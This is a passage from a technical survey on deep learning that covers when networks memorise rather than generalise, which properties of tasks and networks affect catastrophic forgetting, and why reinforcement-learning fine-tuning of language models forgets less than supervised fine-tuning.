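Capacity limits what a network can memorise, but a network with spare capacity may still learn the general rule first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomised some of the labels in image datasets and tracked accuracy on clean validation images during training. This accuracy peaked early, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. They concluded that deep networks learn simple patterns first and memorise noise later. Similarly, the text models of Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues began to lose accuracy on new documents after about five of 60 epochs, while they continued to fit the training documents.

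The order can also be the reverse. In "grokking", a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. Song and Ye studied this in modular division, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a prime *p*, as hours do at twelve. They trained small transformers on half of all the possible problems and treated the outcome as a race between two times:

- The generalisation time is the number of epochs until the network solves 99% of the unseen problems.
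- The memorisation time is the number of epochs that the same network needs to fit 99% of an equally large set of random labels.

Small models generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise every training answer. Larger models memorised faster, and beyond a certain size they memorised first and generalised later. That size varied with the point where the time to memorise and the time to generalise crossed, but did not match it exactly.

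The memorisation time depended mostly on how full the model was. Writing *f* for the bits in the dataset divided by the model's capacity in bits, Song and Ye fitted the curve

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1 *f*) epochs

for values of *f* between about 0.02 and 0.5. A dataset that fills 5% of the capacity takes about 21 epochs to memorise by this formula, and one that fills 50% takes about 3,100. The curve would explain why larger language models memorise the same data faster, though it comes from a fit to small networks on a single type of problem. The generalisation time is also an imperfect measure, since the network may be memorising some answers while it learns the rule.

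More data slows memorisation, so with enough data, models of any size should learn the rule before they memorise the examples. Song and Ye estimate from fitted curves that this happens at a prime of about 168. At primes of 197 and 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten of its runs.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found a similar race in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, yet large ones produce new images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that a model begins to generate good images after a training time that does not depend on the number of training images *n*. It begins to copy training examples later, after a time proportional to *n*.

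Suppose a model trained on 1,000 images produces good pictures after 10,000 steps and starts copying its training images after 100,000. With 4,000 images, it still produces good pictures after 10,000 steps but doesn't start copying until 400,000. Stopping training between these two points gives a model that generalises, though it would have memorised with more training. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the model, copying never begins, however long training lasts. Bonnaire and colleagues support this with experiments on standard image networks and with a simplified model they analysed mathematically.

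Arpit and colleagues' rule therefore holds only under some conditions. Whether a network has memorised its data depends on its size relative to the dataset and on when training stops, so saying that a design "memorises" means little without those two facts.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

For language models, the standard reference on these conditions is still the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues. They tested the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on its own training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Three things raised the share of sequences that they could extract:

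- **Repetition.** The share grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, over a range from 2 to 900. Models rarely reproduced a sequence that occurred only a few times, but it did happen.
- **Size.** A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test sequences.
- **Prompt length.** The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450.

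Larger models are also better at prediction, which could explain the size effect without any extra memorisation. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. The GPT-2 model closest in size to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for GPT-Neo. Larger GPT-2 models did not improve the way larger GPT-Neo models did. The sequences that GPT-2 did complete were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

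The 40% describes a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled with repeated text, because a random sample would have contained too little of it to show a trend. It is therefore not an estimate of how much of the training data the model memorised. Cooper and colleagues found a much lower rate, 0.74% for 50-token continuations, even though their model was far larger, because they drew passages at random from Wikipedia.

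Repetition and model size affect how much a model memorises during training, whereas a longer prompt only makes the memorised content easier to extract. An audit with short prompts will therefore underestimate how much the model has memorised.

Later work has confirmed the trends for repetition and model size, and found that memorisation also depends on how complex a text's structure is. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that, among texts with few copies, models of every size memorised complex ones less often. With more copies, this effect weakened in large models, while small models memorised complex texts slightly more often than simple ones.

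### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Feldman argued that accurate learning sometimes requires memorisation, even though memorisation can look like a way of fitting the training data without learning general patterns. He starts from the observation that a class such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, which differ in species, angle and lighting. A few kinds are common, and a long tail of others are rare.

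Suppose a training set has *n* photographs and one kind of photograph occurs exactly once. If this kind makes up about one in *n* of all photographs, it will probably turn up again, and remembering its label will help. If it is a hundred times rarer, remembering its label is almost useless. The learner cannot tell from a single photograph which case applies, so it has to memorise the useless cases to benefit from the useful ones.

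Feldman turned this into a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E averages over the possible frequencies. The chance of seeing a kind exactly once in *n* examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the fraction τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once.

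Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the *k*th most common kind is 1/*k* as frequent as the most common. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the added error to roughly the 7 points that Feldman reports. Even the best possible learner would have an error of about 15%, because some kinds never appear in training.

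The argument depends on several assumptions. Enough kinds must have a frequency near 1/*n*, because otherwise τ₁ is negligible and memorising gains almost nothing. The kinds must be so distinct that the learner can't infer the label of one from the others. Fitting one example must also improve predictions for the rest of its kind, which Feldman proves for some linear classifiers and considers likely for deep networks. For data with wrong labels, he also assumes that the label on an example seen only once is more likely to be right than any other label. If an example of a common kind of picture has a wrong label, however, the other examples reveal the right one, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

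The most disputable assumption is that the learner cannot tell a useful rare case from a useless one. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), which builds on Feldman's model, shows that this assumption matters, because a learner that could identify the rarest kinds of example could ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues criticise current theory for grouping valid but unusual examples with errors, and they describe tests that might separate the two, such as whether independently trained networks agree on an example. If such tests work well, a network has less need to memorise noise than Feldman's bound implies.

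Feldman and Zhang tested for the predicted effect in real networks. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. The difference is small, but the high-scoring examples included mislabelled pictures, which one would not expect to improve accuracy.

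Feldman and Zhang found stronger support by studying pairs of training and test pictures. They looked for pairs in which a memorised training picture raised the chance of a correct answer on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 2.9% of the test pictures, and most of these test pictures depended on a single training example. The two pictures in a pair usually looked alike, as expected if they belonged to the same rare kind. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has many examples.

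Evidence from limiting memorisation is harder to interpret. Feldman cites differentially private training, which restricts the influence of any single example on the finished network. In one comparison, it lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. But private training also interferes with learning in other ways, so reduced memorisation may not account for all of the loss. By contrast, Arpit and colleagues had found that suitable regularisation made their networks worse at fitting random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Feldman and Zhang object that these networks still memorised many random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a network would perform without memorising.

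In Feldman's account, a memorised example helps only with other examples of its own kind. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) extends the benefit to combinations that never occurred in training. Its model works like a shopper who sees the total on each receipt but not the individual prices. The shopper can learn the prices of common goods from many receipts. Most receipts contain at most one rare item, so subtracting the known prices gives the price of that item. The shopper can then work out the total for two rare items that nobody has bought together.

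Formally, each example contains a few features from a large set, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². Zhou and colleagues analyse the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data best. For test examples that combine *t* rare features, each seen once in training, they show that the expected squared error is at most about σ²*t*. In the receipt comparison, each rare price carries the error of the one receipt it was worked out from, and these errors add up. The result applies to most of the rare features and assumes a linear model, in which correct weights for the individual features always give a correct total.

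Neural networks have no such guarantee, so Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to add up the digits in three images, with 9 the rarest digit. A network that processed each image separately before combining the results did well on new combinations, while one that processed all three images together did much worse. They then added handwritten characters that each appeared exactly once in training. The first type of network could handle two of these characters in one sum, but only if it had memorised the training data; with a strong penalty on large weights, it failed. Such a penalty changes more than memorisation, so this failure is weaker evidence than the contrast between the two designs. That contrast suggests that a memorised rare case is useful in new combinations only if the network can represent it separately from whatever it first appeared with.

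## Which properties of tasks, networks and training change how much is forgotten

Researchers test whether a property of a network affects forgetting by trying to train networks that differ only in that property and comparing their losses on old tasks. But changing one property often changes others. For example, a wider network's features may also change less during training, and it may need a different learning rate.

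Differences in how well networks learned the old task can distort comparisons of how much they forget. Suppose one network's accuracy on that task drops from 100% to 80% and another's drops from 40% to 30%. The first lost more percentage points (20 against 10), but the second lost a larger share of its accuracy (25% against 20%). Graldi and colleagues give this example and therefore report forgetting as a share of peak accuracy. Most earlier studies report it in percentage points.

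### Layers near the output change most

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the layers responsible for forgetting in three common designs of image network. They split the ten classes of CIFAR10 into two tasks of five and gave each task its own output layer, called a head, on top of a shared body. They trained the networks on each task for about 30 epochs, long enough to fit the training images perfectly. A second benchmark used one head for all tasks and kept the labels the same, but changed the kinds of objects pictured under each label. "Electrical device", for instance, could mean lamps in one task and televisions in the next.

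The researchers ran three tests:

- **Comparing activations.** They scored the similarity of each layer's activations before and after training on the new task. Layers near the input barely changed, while layers near the output changed a great deal.
- **Freezing layers.** They froze the lowest layers during training on the new task. The networks still learned it about as well.
- **Resetting layers.** After training on the new task, they returned some layers to their earlier weights. Resetting the highest layers restored much more accuracy on the old task than resetting the lowest ones.

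The reset test is the best evidence that forgetting is concentrated in the higher layers, because it measures performance on the old task directly. Freezing the lower layers shows only that the network could learn the new task without changing them. A change in activations need not cause forgetting, and Ramasesh and colleagues describe a method under which the higher layers can change by any amount without harming the old task. Both tasks also used ordinary photographs, which probably share edges and textures. Tasks that share fewer of these features might disturb the lower layers more.

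Both replay and a form of weight protection called elastic weight consolidation made the higher layers more stable. The 2021 version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* adds that some remedies do this by leading the network to reuse features across tasks, while others store the tasks in directions that do not interfere.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Ramasesh and colleagues also varied how similar the tasks were, and their first results seemed to conflict. When a network had learned to tell two kinds of object apart, training on two other objects caused less forgetting than training on two animals. But when a network had learned two animals and two objects together, further training on objects caused more forgetting of the old object classes than of the animal classes.

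Their explanation is that forgetting is worst when the network represents the old and new tasks as moderately similar. A network trained only on ships and trucks has not learned to represent animals differently from objects, so training on animals interferes with what it has learned. Once it has learned both kinds, it represents them so differently that training on objects largely preserves what it learned about animals. The later section on solvable models derives this effect.

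To test the idea, they created new tasks of graded similarity by blending images and labels:

blended example = λ × new example + (1 − λ) × old example

At λ = 0 the network continues training on the old data, and at λ = 1 it sees only the new data. Forgetting peaked in between. However, blending changes more than similarity. At low λ the old images are still largely present, so part of the protection against forgetting may come from something like replay.

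A different experiment avoids this problem. A network first learned to classify CIFAR-100 pictures into six broad groups, three of animals and three of objects. It was then trained on new species in two of the animal groups, small and medium mammals. Of the four groups whose pictures had not changed, the network forgot large carnivores, the remaining animal group, the most.

Graldi and colleagues varied similarity differently, by shuffling some of the pixels in MNIST digits to create five tasks. They measured similarity by the share of pixels left in place. The more similar the tasks, the less the features changed, and the more feature learning a network could do before forgetting rose sharply. They did not report a peak at intermediate similarity. This may be because all five tasks shared the same ten labels and a single head, so the networks may never have represented even fully shuffled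 digits separately enough to protect the old ones. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in these experiments.

Evidence from outside image classification is weaker. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained an agent to cross a map of connected junctions in as few steps as possible, then trained it on an altered map and tested it on the original. Forgetting varied widely across a hundred trials, and Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity between the maps by itself.

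This null result could have several causes other than a true absence of effect. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so an agent that found a shorter route after the second task counted as having forgotten. The agent also chose its moves partly at random during the test, which could change the number of steps even without further training. The similarity score used the positions of junctions and the sizes of regions on the map, although only the connections matter to the agent.

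The agent also used a table rather than a neural network. The table held a separate value for each action at each junction, so the agent could lose a value only by overwriting that entry. It had no shared weights, so the interference that makes forgetting in deep networks hard to predict could not occur.

### Width

The width of a network is the number of units in its hidden layers. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of width on two sequences of tasks, with five epochs of training per task. One sequence used MNIST digits rotated by 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, and the other divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks. Wider networks forgot less on both sequences. They also learned each new task slightly better, so they did not retain old tasks simply by learning less from new ones.

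Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, extended the range from 2,048 units to 65,536 and added rotated pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives average forgetting in percentage points for the narrowest and widest networks:

| Study | Tasks | Width | Narrowest | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
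| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Rotated digits | 32 to 2,048 units | 36.9 | 26.7 |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Split CIFAR-100 | 1 to 8 times the base width | 37.3 | 29.4 |
| Guha and Lakshman | Rotated digits | 32 to 65,536 units | 37.7 | 26.7 |
| Guha and Lakshman | Rotated clothing | 32 to 65,536 units | 46.0 | 44.6 |
| Guha and Lakshman | Rotated house numbers | 1 to 20 times the base width | 43.8 | 40.1 |
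| Guha and Lakshman | Rotated traffic signs | 1 to 20 times the base width | 45.6 | 40.9 |

Forgetting scores can be compared safely only within a study, because studies may calculate them differently. The accuracies that Guha and Lakshman report suggest that they averaged forgetting over all five tasks, including the last, which could not have been forgotten because no training followed it, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues averaged over only the earlier tasks.

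Guha and Lakshman also proved an upper bound on how far the network's outputs on an old task can move. With everything else fixed, it is proportional to

(number of later tasks) × *W*^(−β)

where *W* is the width and β is a positive number that depends on the data. Fitted values of β were 0.311 for the digits and 0.12 for the clothing. By this formula, doubling the width lowers the bound by 19% and 8% respectively. The proof takes as an assumption, based on experiments, that the weights of wider networks move proportionally less during training.

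They conclude that the benefit of added width levels off. On the digits, though, forgetting fell by about one point with almost every doubling up to 32,768 units, and only the final doubling, beyond that size, brought no improvement. The benefit per added unit did shrink steadily. Going from 32 to 64 units reduced forgetting by 1.7 points, whereas going from 16,384 to 32,768 reduced it by only 1.3. In simple networks trained on the house numbers, extra width made little difference with one hidden layer and increased forgetting with two or three.

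Restricting each task to a random tenth of the hidden units had a far larger effect. In a network with 16,384 units, this cut forgetting on the digits from 27.9 points to 0.2. Two tasks then share about 1% of the units (0.1 × 0.1), which is close to giving each task its own network. The method also requires knowing at test time which task each input belongs to.

Before these studies, Ramasesh and colleagues had found that width hardly affected forgetting, even when they varied the number of weights roughly tenfold. The results may differ because Ramasesh and colleagues trained for about 30 epochs per task and Mirzadeh and colleagues for five. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) questioned whether the theory of infinitely wide networks describes practical ones, a question discussed in the later section on judging explanations.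 According to Graldi and colleagues, the paper also showed that the advantage of wide networks disappears with longer training.

Graldi and colleagues suspected that width helps by making networks lazier. Under the default settings of common software, features move less as a network gets wider, so a comparison of widths is also a comparison of feature learning. To separate the two, they used a pair of rules for scaling a network's outputs and learning rate:

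- The neural tangent parameterisation, which is equivalent to the software default, lets feature learning shrink as width grows.
- The maximal update parameterisation keeps the amount of feature learning constant.

They trained networks on CIFAR10, split into five tasks of two classes, for five epochs per task. Wider networks forgot less under the neural tangent rule but not under the maximal update rule. When they trained for longer under the neural tangent rule, features changed more, forgetting rose and width helped less. This fits the earlier disagreement, although the studies differed in more than training time.

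Their data don't fully support the conclusion that width helps only by reducing feature change. They also varied γ₀, the parameter that runs from lazy to rich, under the maximal update rule. Wider networks still forgot less when γ₀ was below a threshold near 0.1, but not when it was above. The measured feature change had no matching threshold, so something else must contribute to the benefit of width. A better-supported result is that average performance over all tasks was best at a γ₀ of about 0.1 whatever the width, so a developer could tune γ₀ on a small network and then enlarge it.

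### Depth

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that making a network deeper, unlike making it wider, does not reduce forgetting and may increase it. Of two networks with about the same number of weights, the one with two layers of 512 units forgot 29.6 points on the rotated digits, while the one with eight layers of 256 forgot 32.1. The deeper network was also narrower, so the gap does not isolate the effect of depth.

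In their results for networks with a fixed width of 256 units, forgetting was 31.4 points with two layers and 32.1 with eight, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, going from 10 to 16 layers at a fixed width raised forgetting from 33.8 to 37.0 points, but repeated runs varied by more than 2 points. Depth may therefore increase forgetting less than the matched-size comparison suggests. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the effect of depth to larger gradients in the early layers. By the fifth digit task, the first-layer gradient in an eight-layer network was almost three times that in a two-layer one.

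Guha and Lakshman found that forgetting on the clothing and traffic sign datasets rose as the number of hidden layers increased from one to three. On the digit and house number datasets, the effect was too small to interpret. Beyond four hidden layers, forgetting fell on every dataset except the digits, but only because these networks had learned the tasks poorly and had less to forget, so the drop was not an improvement.

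Depth also increases feature learning under the usual scaling rules. Graldi and colleagues therefore tried a modified rule that keeps feature learning constant as layers are added. Under this rule, depth did not change forgetting on CIFAR10. Without it, forgetting rose with depth at first, but the deepest networks failed to learn at all. Graldi and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Pretraining and model size

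Larger models forget less if they are pretrained on a large, varied dataset before the task sequence begins, but not if they start from random weights, according to Graldi and colleagues' summary of *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022).

Graldi and colleagues found something similar without separate pretraining. They divided TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into five tasks of 2, 10 or 40 classes each. Wider networks forgot less with 40 classes per task, but not with 2. With 40 classes, more feature learning beyond a certain level also reduced forgetting instead of increasing it. In those networks, the features changed during the first task but very little during the later ones.

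They infer that a broad first task acts like pretraining because it produces features that later tasks can reuse, so the network is rich during the first task and lazy afterwards. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the variety of the first task from the amount of training. A task with 40 classes contains about 20 times as many images as one with 2 classes, so it involves about 20 times as many training steps at the same number of epochs.

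Among the more recent Qwen2.5 language models, Harmon and colleagues also found that larger models forgot less during instruction training. All of these models were pretrained, so the comparison cannot show whether size would help without pretraining. Forgetting also depends on whether fine-tuning is supervised or uses reinforcement learning, as the next section explains.

### Learning rate and training time

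A single training step on a new task changes the loss on the old one by approximately

change in old loss ≈ −η ∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new

where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step leaves the old loss almost unchanged. If they point in opposing directions, it raises the old loss in proportion to η. Immediately after the network has learned the old task, the old gradient is close to zero, and the damage depends on curvature, the subject of a later section.

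Halving the learning rate does not necessarily halve forgetting, because the network may need about twice as many steps to learn the new task and may forget about as much overall. A fair experiment would compare learning rates at equal performance on the new task.

The available evidence mostly doesn't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of other settings. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite their earlier finding that networks forgot less with a decaying learning rate, smaller batches or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), all of which kept the weights closer to the old solution. In their study of network width, they chose the best settings separately for each network, so the networks may have differed in more than width.

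The same problem affects the results on γ₀. Graldi and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square of γ₀, partly to offset the smaller outputs that a larger γ₀ produces. They suggest this rate may have been too high for rich networks. If so, it could explain some of the sharp rise in forgetting they found at high γ₀.

Longer training increased forgetting in experiments with the neural tangent rule, but very short training left the new tasks poorly learned. The average error was therefore lowest at an intermediate duration, which depended on the network's width.

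Forgetting also depends on how training on a new task begins. A new head starts with random weights, and training it together with the body can disturb features that the old task relies on. Ramasesh and colleagues found that training only the new head for up to five epochs before training the whole network reduced forgetting in all three designs they tested, without appearing to harm performance on the new task.

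### Number, order and repetition of tasks

Guha and Lakshman tested their final networks on every earlier task and found that, at all widths, forgetting grew roughly linearly with the number of tasks learned since. However, later tasks in their sequences were also less similar to the early ones. Four other tasks followed the upright images, and the last used images rotated by 90 degrees. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the loss came from the number of tasks and how much from the angle.

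Other results show that learning more tasks does not always cause more forgetting. In the narrowest networks that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, accuracy on the first digit task fell by 62 points after four more tasks, while accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task fell by only 42 points after 19 more. However, the CIFAR-100 networks had an advantage because they were told which task each image came from.

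The effect of order is hard to isolate because many studies shuffle classes instead of whole tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew random class orders for CIFAR-100, and accuracy just after learning varied by 4 to 7 points between runs. It varied by less than one point when the networks trained on all the classes together. Shuffling classes changes both when they appear and which ones share a task, so this variation is not due to order alone. Ramasesh and colleagues ran two splits of CIFAR10 in both directions, but as a check on their other findings. A study of order should keep the tasks intact and report every task's loss, because average forgetting leaves out whichever task comes last.

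Repetition protects old tasks even if nothing is stored. Suppose that tasks A and B of the two-weight model in the first section alternate, with full training each time. The output on A should be 1:

| Round | Weights after A | Weights after B | Output on A after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.125, 0.875) | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 |

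The loss halves every round as the weights approach (0, 1), which solves both tasks. This model is linear and has a solution that fits both tasks exactly; a real network may have neither advantage. Hetherington and Seidenberg's addition network recovered quickly, which is consistent with a benefit from repetition, but they did not train it on the twos again to test whether the ones had become harder to forget. Any such test must also account for the extra training that a repeated task receives.

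### Factors, evidence and confounders

| Factor | Direction of effect | Settings tested | Known confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task similarity | Most forgetting at intermediate similarity in photographs; less forgetting with greater similarity in shuffled digits; no significant effect in reinforcement learning | CIFAR10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, routes on a map | Blended tasks still contain old images; similarity depends on what the network has learned |
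| Width | Often less forgetting, with smaller gains per added unit | Rotated images, split CIFAR10 and CIFAR-100 | Feature learning, training time and separately tuned settings |
| Share of units used per task | Much less forgetting when each task uses few units | Rotated digits | The network must know the task |
| Amount of feature learning | More forgetting above a threshold, unless tasks are very similar | CIFAR10, MNIST, TinyImageNet | Learning rate rises with γ₀ |
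| Depth | More forgetting in some cases, little effect in others | Rotated images, CIFAR10, CIFAR-100 | Feature learning; very deep networks learn poorly |
| Pretraining and model size | Larger pretrained models forget less | Image networks and language models | Variety and amount of earlier training |
| Learning rate | More damage per step at a higher rate; total effect not isolated | Image networks | Number of steps, batch size and dropout |
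| Training time | More forgetting with longer training | Split CIFAR10 | Short training leaves new tasks poorly learned |
| Number of later tasks | Roughly linear increase | Rotated images | Later tasks are also less similar |
| Task order | Not isolated | CIFAR10, CIFAR-100 | Shuffling classes also changes the tasks |
| Repetition | Less forgetting each time in a linear model | Two-weight model; related evidence from the addition network | Extra training on the old task |

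## Why the choice of fine-tuning method changes how much a language model forgets

Two fine-tuned language models can score the same on a new task and still differ greatly in how much they have forgotten. The score counts only correct answers, and most tasks can be answered correctly in many ways. A mathematics problem, for example, may have one solution, but the working can be written out in many ways. Different fine-tuning methods teach a model different ways of answering, and learning some of these disrupts its existing abilities more than learning others.

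Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Both fine-tuned models below are right 99% of the time:

| Model | A | B | C | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model that keeps both answers | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model that prefers A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.72 |

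The last column uses the formula

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

where *p* is the starting model and *q* the fine-tuned one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The model that prefers A has moved four times as far, because it has also learned to avoid B, which the task did not require.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers, usually written by people or another model. In online reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model's policy is its distribution over answers, and on-policy data are answers written by the current version of the model.

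In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires picking the right software command. For RL they used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. They trained dozens of models with different settings to find the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six older benchmarks. Scores on the older benchmarks hardly moved as RL improved performance on the new task, but fell as SFT improved it. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains with SFT came with large losses on the older benchmarks. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can and then tested on drawers showed the same pattern.

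Tracing the trade-off helps rule out that one method merely trained the model harder. However, the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so the comparison changes both the method and the source of the answers.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop on tasks other than the one in training, including mathematics and two safety tests. The table shows the larger models, in percentage points:

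| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

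These figures are averages, so they can hide losses on individual questions. SFT gained more than RL on IFEval, which may explain part of its larger drop. That explanation doesn't apply to Countdown, where RL gained more and still forgot less.

Answer format may account for some of the SFT losses, as with the code-trained models in Harmon and colleagues' study. After SFT on Countdown number puzzles, Llama's win rate on a test of ordinary chat fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after RL it was 42.0%.

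### Divergence from the starting model as a predictor

To find out what causes the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, the network only had to get the parity right, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing.

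In one version of SFT, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. In another, even digits were randomly labelled 0 or 4, and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any label of the right parity. As in the language models, RL caused less forgetting at the same accuracy. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned networks, measured on the digits, the results from all methods fell on a single curve.

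They compared this predictor with others by fitting a quadratic curve to each. *R*² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Predictor | *R*² |
|---|---|
| KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

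The two directions of KL predicted forgetting almost equally well, and both did so far better than the size of the weight change, which many remedies for forgetting try to limit. Shenfeld and colleagues also examined a report that RL changes only a small share of the weights. They traced this finding to the 16-bit number format used in training, which rounds very small updates to zero. In 32-bit format, RL changed weights throughout the network and performed the same.

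A good fit does not show that divergence causes forgetting, because longer or more aggressive training could increase both. An experiment with specially constructed labels gives stronger evidence. For each digit, the researchers took the starting network's probabilities for the labels of the right parity, scaled them up to sum to one, and drew the training labels from the result. Of all labellings that are always correct, this one is closest to the starting network. SFT on these labels forgot even less than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off, so the difference in forgetting comes from the labels and not from the RL algorithm itself.

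In the language models, the same kind of fit gave an *R*² of 0.71. The predictor would be useful because it needs data only from the new task, and nobody can test a language model on everything it used to know. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a shift on the new task damages performance on old ones, and they leave open whether the relationship holds in frontier models, which are far larger than the ones they tested.

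### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

Consider a single round of training in which the model samples answers, discards the wrong ones and learns from the rest. If *p* is the model's current distribution, the kept answers follow *p* restricted to the right answers and scaled up to sum to one. Call this *p*_right. For any distribution *q* that contains only right answers,

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = KL(*q* ‖ *p*_right) − log(probability of a right answer under *p*)

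The last term is the same for every *q*, so the divergence is smallest when *q* equals *p*_right. In the example with answers A, B and C, discarding C gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has a divergence of −log 0.8 = 0.22 nats. A model that always answered A would have a divergence of 0.92 nats. SFT on a teacher's answers would push the model towards always answering A if the teacher preferred A.

*RL's Razor* proves that repeated rounds of this kind lead to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes that the set of policies the model can represent has a particular geometric form, which is generally not true of neural networks. It therefore suggests that real models tend towards this closest policy, but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

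Unlike SFT, RL also learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task, combining either on-policy or fixed data with training that either used wrong answers or left them out. Both on-policy methods forgot little and stayed closer to the starting model than the other two. Adding wrong answers to training on fixed data did not help.

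Chen and colleagues ruled out two more explanations. RL for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, gave smaller gains but similarly low forgetting.

A method called Self-SFT caused more forgetting than the argument from discarded answers would lead us to expect. The starting model writes five answers to each question, and training uses the correct ones. These answers come from *p*_right, the closest target to the starting model, so the model should forget little. But when Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU this way, it ended up far from the starting model and lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it trained on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

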